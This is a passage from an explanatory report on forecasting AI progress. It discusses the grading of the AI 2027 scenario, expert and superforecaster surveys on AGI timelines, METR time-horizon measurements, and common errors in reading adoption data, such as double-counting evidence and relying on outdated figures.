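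AI's contribution to AI research, which Newman considered the most important part of the scenario, got the worst-looking grade, 17%. The grade is easy to misread because *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its authors say that growth since then was close to what they predicted. As an invented example, suppose they had predicted that AI's speed-up of research would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and later decided that it had really risen from 1.05 to 1.25. The true rise would be 0.2 out of a predicted 0.3, or 67%, but measured from the old starting point of 1.2, it would be only 0.05, or 17%.

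In August, research uplift was still far behind the other measures. By November, the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The change probably came partly from a very rapid rise in AI's contribution and partly from poor measurement.

The grade also combines AI's abilities with its adoption and public awareness of it. Public awareness was the scenario's biggest error in August. In the discussion under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters conceded that awareness perhaps shouldn't count, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have made the estimated dates earlier.

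### What expert panels expect

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about superintelligence. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Patel notes that AI can already do this.

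Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

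Those medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The definition requires AI to be on sale and affordable but doesn't require anyone to use it, so it includes almost no adoption lag.

In another question, which came closer to measuring effects, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute doesn't say in its summary whether adoption figures caused the increases.

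On average, experts gave a 35% chance of an impact at level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. Still, many experts seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the AGI definition, so they are not simply adding a lag to a date for AGI.

The panel's record gives some reason to expect earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Mythos Preview at 3.1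 hours. The survey also took place months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the panel's views may be quite different now.

### Common mistakes with adoption data

Amodei's prediction about code was far bolder than Krishna's in the same week, so its failure can't show that adoption was slower than the field expected. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 had critics too. Redwood Research argued in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that it was unlikely to come true, and wished the company had made more precise predictions for the years before. Treating some people's forecasts as the field's can also make timelines look shorter. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Some do, but in the spring the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put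 even AGI decades away.

People also count the same evidence more than once. In the invented example, the surge in coding raised the forecast from 40% to 57%. Someone who sees that surge in GitHub's data and then in a survey of developers, and updates fully both times, will reach 73%. The survey adds some information, but far less than a second surge would. In November 2026, a reader could have seen METR's estimate in METR's own report, in a news story by AP (2026) and in the AI Futures Project's new forecast, all based on the same 11 weeks at Anthropic.

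Professional forecasters also have to avoid treating related evidence as independent. In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave him similar dates. He had chosen the parameters for all three, though he hadn't calculated the results beforehand. He then treated the grading of *AI 2027* as another source of evidence, although that grade also includes uplift and revenue. The effect was small, because he moved his date forward by only a month.

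Outdated figures cause larger forecasting errors for AI than for most technologies. A forecaster who relied in September on March's figure for agents' share of GitHub pull requests would have been wrong by a factor of more than two. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down could also mislead forecasters, because it applies only to early-2025 models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

AI can also be widely used and still have only a small effect on output. Most professional developers already use coding agents, so the lag before first use is nearly over for them, but the amount of finished software has grown much less than usage. A forecaster predicting when software output will double still needs to add most of the lag.
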